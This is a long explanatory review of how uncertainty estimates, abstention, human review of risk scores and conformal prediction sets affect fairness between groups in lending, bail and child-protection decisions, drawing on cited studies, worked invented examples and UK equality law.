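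Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Bias, used here in the statistical sense and not to mean prejudice, is the error added when the majority prediction differs from the best one. Variance is the error added because a single model sometimes differs from the majority. When the majority is wrong about somebody, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance reduces error in those cases and the formula subtracts it.

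The gap between groups is the sum of the gaps in the three parts. In this invented example, each part has a different remedy.

| Part of the error rate | Group A | Group B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 12% | Collect more informative inputs |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 3% | 9% | Collect more records |
| Total | 15% | 24% | |

Variance accounts for six of the nine points, so the lender should begin by collecting more records from group B. If noise accounted for most of the gap, more records of the same kind would do little to reduce it. Noise corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, while bias and variance correspond to epistemic uncertainty. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' error rates unless it gets new information or predicts less well than it could for at least one group.

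An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to separate, because nobody knows what the best possible prediction would be. Chen and colleagues tried several methods on American census records, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One method gave an estimate of 10% to 19% for the noise for men, and another gave 0.1% to 4%.

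A more practical test is to train the model on increasing amounts of data and plot each group's error rate. A curve that is still falling suggests that more records would help, and the level where it flattens reflects noise and any remaining bias. In the census data, the model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the researchers estimated that unlimited data would reduce it to about 4 percentage points. But the model also wrongly predicted high earnings for a larger share of low-earning men than of low-earning women, and the researchers expected a gap of about 8 percentage points to remain in that error rate.

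To find inputs the model might be missing, the researchers looked for kinds of people with especially large gaps in error rates between groups. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs, the figures were 54% and 46%. "Manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay, so more detailed job titles might help. The researchers used the same approach on a model that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital could start by collecting better data on those patients.

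### Whether retraining changes the prediction

Variance also matters to Ana herself. If a slightly different sample of past borrowers would have led to a model that approved her, she was refused partly by luck. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by training many models on resampled data and calculating the chance that two of them agree about a person:

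self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (models that flag) × (models that don't) / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models. Ana's self-consistency is 1 if all 100 models flag her, 0.68 if 80 do, and about 0.5 if 50 do, in which case her result is effectively random.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on the COMPAS data. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5. Self-consistency was almost the same across races. In a census dataset similar to the one above, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. The researchers concluded that most standard fairness datasets show only small gaps in error rates once an analyst accounts for this arbitrariness, even without a fairness correction.

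Self-consistency doesn't require anyone's actual outcome, so an auditor can calculate it for applicants the lender refused. But it doesn't measure accuracy. If the police records used for training are biased, all 101 models may learn the same bias and agree perfectly.

Self-consistency also combines two different problems. *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three models and a 50% cutoff. One person gets scores of 20%, 85% and 90%, and another gets 49%, 51% and 52%. Two of the three models put each person above the cutoff, so self-consistency is the same for both. But the models disagree strongly about the first person's score, while they all place the second person near the cutoff. The researchers therefore measure epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation of the scores and aleatoric uncertainty by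 their average entropy.

They trained 200 models of each type on resampled data and tested them on seven datasets. For leading model types, average entropy differed between groups by as much as 0.29 bits, while the standard deviation never differed by more than 0.05. Entropy can reach 1 and the standard deviation only 0.5, but the gap in entropy is still much larger after accounting for this difference in scale. As expected, more training data reduced only epistemic uncertainty. For these datasets, better inputs therefore look more likely than more records to make predictions equally certain for every group.

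Khan and colleagues suggest choosing among equally accurate models partly by how evenly both kinds of uncertainty are spread across groups. On their data, this narrowed 50 to 100 acceptable models to a handful.

### Equal accuracy with unequal uncertainty

Standard fairness measures can miss these differences entirely. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small synthetic datasets.

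| Dataset | Accuracy in the two groups | Uncertainty in the first group, compared with the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% and 95% | Aleatoric 4.68 times as high |
| 2 | 95% and 95% | Epistemic 2.75 times as high |
| 3 | 74% and 93% | Both kinds about equal |

The third dataset shows that equal uncertainty doesn't guarantee equal errors either, so an auditor needs to check both. Kuzucu and colleagues define a model as fair if its average uncertainty is the same in each group, but this works better as a diagnostic than as a requirement. If young borrowers' finances really are harder to predict, a model should be less certain about them, and a developer who forced the averages to match would make the uncertainty estimates less accurate.

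On the COMPAS data, Kuzucu and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 4.35 times as high for people under 25 as for people over 45. These ratios compare tiny numbers, with epistemic uncertainty making up only 0.0010 of the younger group's total of 0.3469. Cooper and colleagues, however, found that retraining changed predictions about equally often for both races. The two studies used different models and measures, so an auditor could reach either conclusion about the same defendants.

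### Whether the estimates can be trusted

*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) introduces a benchmark for testing uncertainty estimates. It covers ten datasets, five with yes-or-no outcomes and five with numerical ones such as grades. The benchmark requires estimates to be consistent, meaning that a small change in the training settings barely alters them, and calibrated, meaning that outcomes vary more among people with higher uncertainty estimates. Consistency alone is not enough, because a method whose estimates are always zero is perfectly consistent.

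For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest method was the best overall. It trains one model to predict a probability p and reports the uncertainty as √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.42 for Ana's 23%. On the COMPAS data, its calibration penalty was 0.6 (lower is better), while three methods that retrain many models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. Giving everyone a 50% chance would score about 0.7. The comparison favours the simple method, because it is trained to minimise this penalty and two of the others, including self-consistency, were not designed to measure how much outcomes vary. But in a separate check, those two methods' estimates also had no clear relation to how far outcomes differed from predictions.

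The winning estimate has a serious limitation. Like the entropy of a score, it ignores any disagreement between models.

For numerical outcomes, the spread between retrained models' predictions was consistent but badly calibrated. Retrained models can all predict nearly the same grade for a student even though the grades of similar students vary widely. Methods that train a model to predict both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary did far better.

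Rosenblatt and Witter also report that these methods made predictions fairer without any fairness correction, but part of the improvement probably comes from how they measured fairness. Their measure replaces each prediction with a bell curve as wide as its uncertainty, then finds the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Wider curves overlap more, which shrinks the gap. If a model predicts 50 for everyone in one group and 60 for everyone in the other, the gap is 100 percentage points. A standard deviation of 10 around each prediction reduces the gap to 38 points, and a standard deviation of 20 reduces it to 20 points, although the predictions haven't changed. In the law school data, the gap fell from 97 points to 20, but the gap in the students' actual results was 48. In all five datasets, the gap measured with these curves was smaller than the gap in actual results.

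Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are the least reliable, though they are the ones auditors would most like to use to find groups with too little data. When Rosenblatt and Witter changed only the depth of the decision trees, accuracy barely changed, but the disagreement between retrained models changed drastically for some people. For the most affected defendant in the COMPAS data, it varied across nearly its whole possible range. Khan and colleagues also found that both kinds of uncertainty depended heavily on the type of model and on how they prepared the data. Young's 2026 proof, described earlier, shows that models can agree completely about people they have no information about.

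An auditor should therefore treat a high epistemic estimate for group B as a reason to investigate. One easy test is to retrain the model several times, each time leaving out a random half of group B's records. If the model's error rate for group B clearly rises, the group probably still has too few records, and adding more should help. If the error rate barely changes, the lender would do better to look for more informative inputs or try another kind of model.

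## Referring uncertain cases to a person

An organisation with a reasonably reliable uncertainty estimate can use it to decide which cases the model should not handle alone. With abstention, the system withholds its prediction when its confidence is below a threshold, and usually a person decides instead. This makes sense for bail, loans and medicine, where mistakes are serious and experts are available. But abstention can help one group much more than another, and you can't see this from overall accuracy.

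### How abstention works

Suppose for simplicity that Ana's lender flagged only applicants who scored above 50%. With a score of 23%, the model would predict that she will repay, with a confidence of 77%. The lender first chooses the share decided, which is the share of cases the model handles itself, say 80%. It then runs the model on past cases held back from training, ranks them by confidence and finds the threshold that 80% of them exceed. If that threshold is 81%, the system withholds Ana's prediction and a loan officer reviews her file. (With the lender's real cutoff of 20%, the system would measure confidence by distance from that cutoff instead.)

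In this invented example, the model assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly | 700 | 350 |
| Decided wrongly | 20 | 150 |
| Referred to a person | 280 | 500 |
| Accuracy if the model decides everyone | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy among decided cases | 97.2% | 70% |

Abstention raises the model's overall accuracy from 80% to 86%, but its accuracy for group B does not improve, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 27 percentage points.

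### Confident mistakes

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). They used five datasets in which models were known to rely on a misleading clue, and defined each group by its combination of clue and correct answer.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the model abstained more |
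|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird in photos | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | A support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

The X-ray task shows why abstention can fail. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet. The model assigns these patients a high probability of being healthy, so a confidence threshold doesn't send them to a doctor.

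Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. Even on MultiNLI, where it helped every group, it helped the worst group least. When the model went from deciding every case to deciding half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity called the margin. If p is the probability the model gives to its own prediction, its confidence is

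½ × log(p/(1 − p))

This is zero at 50% and about 1 at 88%. The margin equals the confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong, so a confident mistake has a large negative margin. A threshold of τ removes everyone with a margin between −τ and τ, which leaves

accuracy = (share with margin ≥ τ) / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

Suppose three groups have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages.

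| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% |

Abstention makes the third group's results worse because most of its confident predictions are wrong. The first two groups improve, but the gap between them grows from about 24 to 27 points. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if accuracy starts below 50%, as it did for the worst group in CelebA.

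### A fairer comparison

Some growth in the gap might be unavoidable when a model abstains. To test this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with an imaginary system that kept the same number of right and wrong predictions but chose them at random, regardless of group. In the invented example, the real system keeps 1,050 of the model's 1,600 correct predictions and 170 of its 400 mistakes. If the random system kept those same proportions in each group, accuracy would be 93.3% in group A and 78.3% in group B, a gap of 15 points instead of 27. On all five datasets, the real systems did worse for the worst group than the random ones.

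They also worked out what it would take to match it. A system that starts to abstain first drops the cases closest to 50%. If the model has an error rate of 10% for most people and 30% for the worst group, these borderline cases must be at least three times as common in the worst group. Simulated groups rarely met this condition. The condition also means that a high referral rate for group B is not in itself a sign of harm, since referring both groups equally often could leave more of group B's mistakes in place.

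The best remedy the researchers found was to make the model equally accurate for every group before allowing it to abstain. Their method, group DRO, minimises the error of the group with the highest error, instead of the average error. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the same rate as in the random comparison, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert. The developer needs to know people's groups during training but not afterwards. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this result, because the model could still be confidently wrong more often for one group, but in these tests group DRO also made the groups' margins more alike.

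### What later studies found

Jones and colleagues chose datasets with strong misleading clues, so their results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does with lending or court records. Rosenblatt and Witter tested abstention on five tabular datasets and found that it reliably reduced errors but had no reliable effect on fairness. As the model abstained more, the gap between groups in how often it flagged people sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, much as it did when the model abstained at random.

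On American census data about income, Rosenblatt and Witter's most accurate method decided 83% of cases and cut the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap in flagging rates barely changed, from 18 points to 19. A correction designed to equalise flagging rates cut that gap to 3 points without abstaining, but made one more error per 100 people. Methods that decided every case did best on five of six fairness measures, and abstaining methods did best on the sixth, predictive parity. Rosenblatt and Witter see this as a challenge to Cooper and colleagues, who had reported that abstaining on arbitrary predictions made models fairer. But most of the winning methods were built to improve fairness and the abstaining ones were not, so the comparison does not rule out combining the two approaches.

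Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, used the same income data but compared combinations of race and sex, and found a much larger problem. When the system decided 80% of cases and abstained on the least certain, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But among people with high incomes, it became less likely to underestimate white men and more likely to underestimate everyone else. The gap in this error rate between white men and Black women reached 40 points. (The paper counts high income as the "positive" result and so calls this a false negative rate.)

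Their alternative, IFAC, also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. It first searches the model's predictions for patterns, such as predicting low incomes for Black women in management far more often than for other managers of the same age. If a person fits one of these patterns, IFAC compares the outcomes of the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. If the shares with high incomes differ by more than 30 percentage points, it treats the prediction as suspect.

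| | Confident prediction | Unconfident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Not suspect | Keep it | Refer it |
| Suspect | Refer it | Reverse it |

IFAC halved the gap to 20 points, while accuracy was 80% instead of 83%. The improvement was smaller on criminal records from Wisconsin, but the error rates became nearly equal when the researchers lowered the threshold for treating a prediction as suspect.

A reviewer also sees why IFAC referred a case. In one example, the similar white men mostly had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so a reviewer might keep the prediction of a low income. In another, they had the same education and hours, so a reviewer might reverse it. The researchers left tests with real reviewers to future work. The reversals in the bottom right cell of the table are harder to defend, because IFAC makes them partly because of race and sex and no person checks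 them. An American lender that did this would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

Other researchers have studied who gets referred. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes algorithms by Yin and colleagues that balance abstentions across groups. It also describes a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that some fairness criteria, including equalized odds, can't always be met unless the model is allowed to abstain. The paper reports that abstaining when confidence is low affects small subgroups most. Its own method uses evidence from larger groups that contain the small one, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

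Referral rates are sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models of how well school pupils were learning mathematics. When the models withheld about 20% of predictions overall, they withheld between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate did rise with age, from 15–18% in the younger years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils got harder questions.

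### What happens to the referred cases

All these studies measured accuracy or fairness on the cases the model decided. The people it refers still get a decision, and the result for each group depends on the reviewers:

final accuracy = share decided × accuracy on decided cases + share referred × reviewers' accuracy

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everyone | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
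| Reviewers are right 75% of the time for both groups | 91% | 72.5% | 18.5 points |
| Reviewers are right 75% of the time for A and 65% for B | 91% | 67.5% | 23.5 points |

If reviewers judge both groups equally well, the overall gap narrows slightly, even though the gap among cases decided automatically widened to 27 points. If reviewers are worse at judging group B, the overall gap widens, and group B would have been better off without referrals.

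Referral helps a group only if the reviewers do better than the model would have on the same cases. The model would have been right about 200 of the 280 people referred from group A and 350 of the 500 from group B, or about 70% of each. Reviewers who are right 65% of the time for group B make 25 more mistakes than the model would have. The whole system then makes 1,585 correct decisions out of 2,000 instead of 1,600.

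An auditor should therefore evaluate the final decisions for everyone and compare the reviewers' decisions with the model's withheld predictions, which the system should record. The auditor should also count false positives and false negatives separately, because a reviewer who refuses every uncertain applicant could be as accurate as one who judges carefully.

The auditor should also check who set the threshold and why. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to avoid people it would prefer not to serve. A lender could refer most of group B to a slow manual process and lose many of them as customers without refusing anyone.

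### How officials use risk scores

The best evidence about human reviewers comes from studies of courts and child protection agencies, where officials see a risk score and can overrule it. In most of these studies, officials saw a score in every case, so the studies are only indirect evidence about referring uncertain cases.

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which estimates the risk that someone who has just been arrested will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the PSA uses age and criminal history but not race or sex, and that the judge can ignore its recommendation. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the PSA.

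Randomisation partly solves the selective labels problem, because the cases decided with the score and those decided without it should contain about the same number of people who would be rearrested if released. Suppose each set has 1,000 people. Without the score, a judge releases 600 people who are not rearrested and 150 who are. With it, the judge releases 620 who are not rearrested and 140 who are. Nobody knows what the people who were not released would have done, but the score has apparently spared bail for 20 people who would not have been rearrested and led the judge to set bail for 10 more who would have been.

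*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the real trial and found no such improvement. Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rates, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female arrestees. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendations in about 30% of cases without the score and 25% with it. When they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the decision. If the court had followed the score automatically, it would have set more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees.

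Judges in Utah disagreed with the same score in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In 52.7% of the cases without the score, the judge set cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. Showing judges the score lowered that share to 46.1%. Even then, judges set cash bail for about 72% of the people the PSA recommended releasing.

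An override is not necessarily a mistake. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, not whether bail would change that outcome. Some people would be rearrested with or without bail, and bail could make others more likely to offend. A judge may therefore accept the prediction that a defendant is high-risk but still override the recommendation and release them because bail would do no good.

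Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. Sargeant and colleagues apply this evidence to lenders, though the decisions were about bail. The study also found that the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court could send uncertain cases to those judges if it knew in advance who they were, but Sargeant and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how to identify them.

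Overrides can also widen racial gaps. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a released defendant reoffended. But judges overrode those recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to a review of earlier work in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). This finding is hard to reconcile with Stevenson's, described earlier, that releases within each Kentucky county rose by similar amounts for both races. Both could be true if much of the racial difference was between counties.

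In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but were lenient to young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk. They also relied on the tool less over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites Stevenson and Doleac's conclusion from their Virginia study that a less biased score does not necessarily lead to less biased decisions.

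The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. Lee and colleagues report that hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used their own judgement alongside a risk score reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. In another study, workers were less likely to follow a score when the computer displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

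In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and for some families they could consult a score from 1 to 20. Access to the score cut later hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations. Workers also investigated fewer of the Black children with low risk scores, whom they had previously investigated much more often than similar children. But Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, and the apparent reductions in health gaps between groups were not statistically significant.

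The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that it saved them time looking up a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. It helped most in complex cases, including some where workers said they were unsure. A system that withheld predictions in difficult cases might have lost some of that benefit, although a worker's doubt is not the same as a model's uncertainty.

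Showing people a model's score sometimes has little effect on their decisions. Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models for a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. The models gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale, but showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cutoff, so a loan officer with little other information might rely on the score more.

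The evidence on race from courts remains weak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one earlier review that rated more than half of its studies as having a serious risk of bias. Another, covering 21 articles, found little evidence that scores worsened racial disparities, but it also found a lack of good studies.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

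Given this record, an organisation can't assume that people will handle uncertain cases better without seeing the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues therefore prefer selective friction, which shows the prediction with a yellow flag, to abstention, which withholds it. An uncertain prediction can still contain useful information, and with selective friction everyone goes through the same process.

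A warning can still harm applicants. Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about those whom the model tentatively predicts will repay but a loan officer refuses. The officer may know something the model doesn't, may be prejudiced, or may treat the flag itself as a reason to refuse. In the invented example, the yellow flag would appear on 500 people in group B and 280 in group A. If it led officers to refuse an additional 10% of the people flagged, 50 people in group B and 28 in group A would lose a loan.

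People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the warning. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required five written warnings with every COMPAS report, including one about studies that had questioned how the tool classified minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool and tend to anchor on the score they have seen. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

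They therefore prefer warnings mainly for legal reasons. They say it is still an open question whether warnings improve decisions, and call for studies of whether warnings change override rates more for some groups than for others.

### UK equality law

Sargeant and colleagues believe theirs is the first detailed analysis of these designs under UK law. The Equality Act 2010 covers lending, policing and criminal justice, and bans two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Even a good motive generally can't justify it. An uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty also depends on data quality and model fit, so it doesn't correspond closely enough to any one protected characteristic.

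Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify the rule. Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups, and Ana's lender refers 28% of one and 50% of the other to manual review. Sargeant and colleagues think the longer waits and less consistent decisions in manual review are enough to count as a particular disadvantage.

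The lender would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals. Whether it can do so depends partly on the reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers are right 75% of the time for both groups, referrals reduce mistakes overall and the lender has an argument. If they are right only 65% of the time for group B, referrals increase mistakes and the argument fails.

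Even if referrals work, the lender must consider less discriminatory alternatives. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting different uncertainty thresholds for each group, or showing a warning instead of abstaining. Recalibration is the obvious first step when the extra uncertainty about group B comes from miscalibration. Separate thresholds may be direct discrimination because they treat people differently by race. A warning is easier to justify than abstention, but it could also be unlawful if it led officers to refuse more people from one group.

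This legal argument is in tension with the result from Jones and colleagues. A group for which the model makes more mistakes may need more referrals to benefit equally from abstention, but the law may treat the extra referrals as a disadvantage. A lender can reduce this disadvantage by making manual review quick, consistent and at least as accurate as the model.

Unlike private lenders, public bodies also have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect equality, called the public sector equality duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. A police force that buys a reoffending score should therefore ask the supplier about calibration within groups before using it, and keep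 checking afterwards.

Data protection law may encourage organisations to add a reviewer who does very little. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps stricter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, but by default it allows most fully automated decisions if people can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act leaves the government to clarify. A lender might therefore avoid them by having an officer approve whatever the model predicts. Abstention doesn't prevent this, because officers could examine the uncertain cases carefully and still approve the model's confident predictions without checking them.

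Sargeant and colleagues recommend that officials record whether they agreed with each prediction and why, and that the system record how uncertain each prediction was. A lender could also run a trial that randomly assigns each uncertain case to one of three designs, in which the officer sees no prediction, the prediction alone, or the prediction with a warning. If officers refuse around 30% of these applicants, the lender would need about 650 from group B under each design to measure a difference in refusal rates to within five percentage points.

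## Showing decision makers a set of possible answers

Such a trial could also test a design in which the loan officer sees a list of possible answers, short when the model's uncertainty is low and longer when it is high. Statisticians call this list a prediction set and usually build it with conformal prediction. The method guarantees how often the set will contain the true answer, but the sets may still help people decide better about some groups than others.

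### How conformal prediction works

Suppose Ana's lender predicts three outcomes instead of two: repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. It wants 90% of its prediction sets to contain the true answer. It takes 19 past borrowers whose records it did not use in training and gives each one a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to what actually happened

If the model gave a borrower a 90% chance of repaying on time and she did, her score is 0.10. The lender ranks the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1) × 90%, rounded up, where n is the number of held-out borrowers. With 19 borrowers, that is the 18th score, say 0.75. For each new applicant, the lender scores every possible answer the same way and keeps those that score 0.75 or less.

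| Possible answer | Model's probability for Ana | Score | In Ana's set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 48% | 0.52 | Yes |
| Repays late | 29% | 0.71 | Yes |
| Defaults | 23% | 0.77 | No |

An applicant with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% would get a set with one answer, and an applicant with 40%, 32% and 28% would get all three.

If new applicants come from the same population as the 19 borrowers, a new applicant's score for the true outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when the lender ranks it with the other 19. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true answer 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be long. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) also gives an upper limit. If no scores tie, coverage (how often the set contains the true answer) exceeds the target by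 at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of borrowers used to set the threshold, here 19.

These figures are averages over all the samples of 19 borrowers the lender might have drawn. With a sample that small, there is about an 8% chance that the lender's threshold covers less than 80% of new applicants. With 1,000 borrowers, coverage will usually be within two percentage points of the target.

The guarantee also fails if the new applicants differ from the held-out borrowers, for example because a recession has started. A lender that knows outcomes only for the people it accepted has no guarantee for the kind of people it refuses.

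The target accuracy applies to all prediction sets together, and short sets can fall below it. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) considers a court that predicts one of two outcomes for each offender with a 95% target. It describes a forecast of a single outcome as correct about 95 times in 100, which is too high if many sets contain both outcomes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 offenders get a set with both. Those sets can't be wrong, so all 50 expected misses fall on the other 500 offenders, whose forecasts are right only 90% of the time.

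When a prediction is yes or no, a set containing both answers helps an official no more than abstention does. Broden and colleagues built 900 versions of the German unemployment model, and the share of job seekers who got both answers ranged from 11% to 33% across versions.

### Equal coverage for every group

Suppose the lender uses one threshold for 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. Its sets contain the true answer for 744 people in group A (93%) and 156 in group B (78%), so overall coverage is exactly 90%. Group A has 24 more correct sets than a 90% rate would give it, and group B has 24 fewer. In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that this surplus and shortfall always balance when scores vary continuously.

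An auditor who checks only broad groups can miss differences in coverage within them. Broden and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage, and the median across their models was 91.1% for non-German job seekers. But it was 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women.

The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The lender ranks the scores of held-out borrowers from group B alone, takes a threshold from them and uses it only for group B. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a standard of fairness, called equalized coverage, in *With Malice Towards None*. They tested it on a survey of 15,656 Americans, with a model that predicted how much medical care each person would use. Because the outcome was a number, the model gave a range instead of a list.

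| Calibration | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length of range, non-white | Length of range, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Separate thresholds | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |

The lengths are on a logarithmic scale. With separate thresholds, a range starting at zero use would extend to about 14 for a non-white person and 22 for a white person on the survey's measure of visits. Both ranges are imprecise, but they are equally reliable.

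Romano and colleagues knew that people might see the unequal lengths as unfair, but argued that a longer range shows the decision maker that the model's predictions are less certain for a group, and that hiding this would remove a reason to collect better data or improve the model. This is a strong argument for showing the lengths to an auditor or developer, who can act on them. A loan officer with an applicant waiting can't collect more data, so a longer range only makes the prediction less useful to them.

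Romano and colleagues got shorter ranges when they trained one model on everybody and set only the thresholds by group than when they trained a separate model for each group. They also tried a method that estimates the top and bottom of each person's range directly. With one threshold for everybody, this method's coverage was 90.5% and 89.4% for the two groups. A better way of estimating uncertainty can therefore remove most of a coverage gap without using race.

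### What happened when people used the sets

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions. They recruited 600 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- Naming the occupation of a person in a photo, from 20 options, after seeing the photo for one second. The researchers compared photos of people in different age groups.
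- Naming the occupation of the subject of a short biography, from 10 options. They compared men's and women's biographies.
- Naming the emotion in a voice recording, from eight options. They compared male and female speakers.

For each task, 50 participants worked without help and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets. One group's sets came from a single threshold and another's from separate thresholds. The third group saw "average-k" sets, which keep every answer above a fixed probability, chosen to give the sets a certain average size. These sets have no formal coverage guarantee, but the researchers tuned them to reach about 90% coverage. Every participant answered 20 practice questions and then 50 more, and those who saw sets could choose an answer outside them.

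The researchers measured how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones). With separate thresholds, the odds were 1.43 times as high as without help for female speakers and 1.12 times as high for male speakers. If unaided accuracy was 60% for both groups, it would rise to 68% for female speakers and 63% for male speakers. Dividing 1.43 by 1.12 gives 1.28, a measure of the benefit gap. A value of 1 would mean that the sets helped both groups equally.

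| Task | Type of set | Gap in coverage | Gap in average set size | Largest ratio between groups' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | One threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | Separate thresholds | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photos | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate thresholds | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
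| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Recordings | One threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Separate thresholds | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

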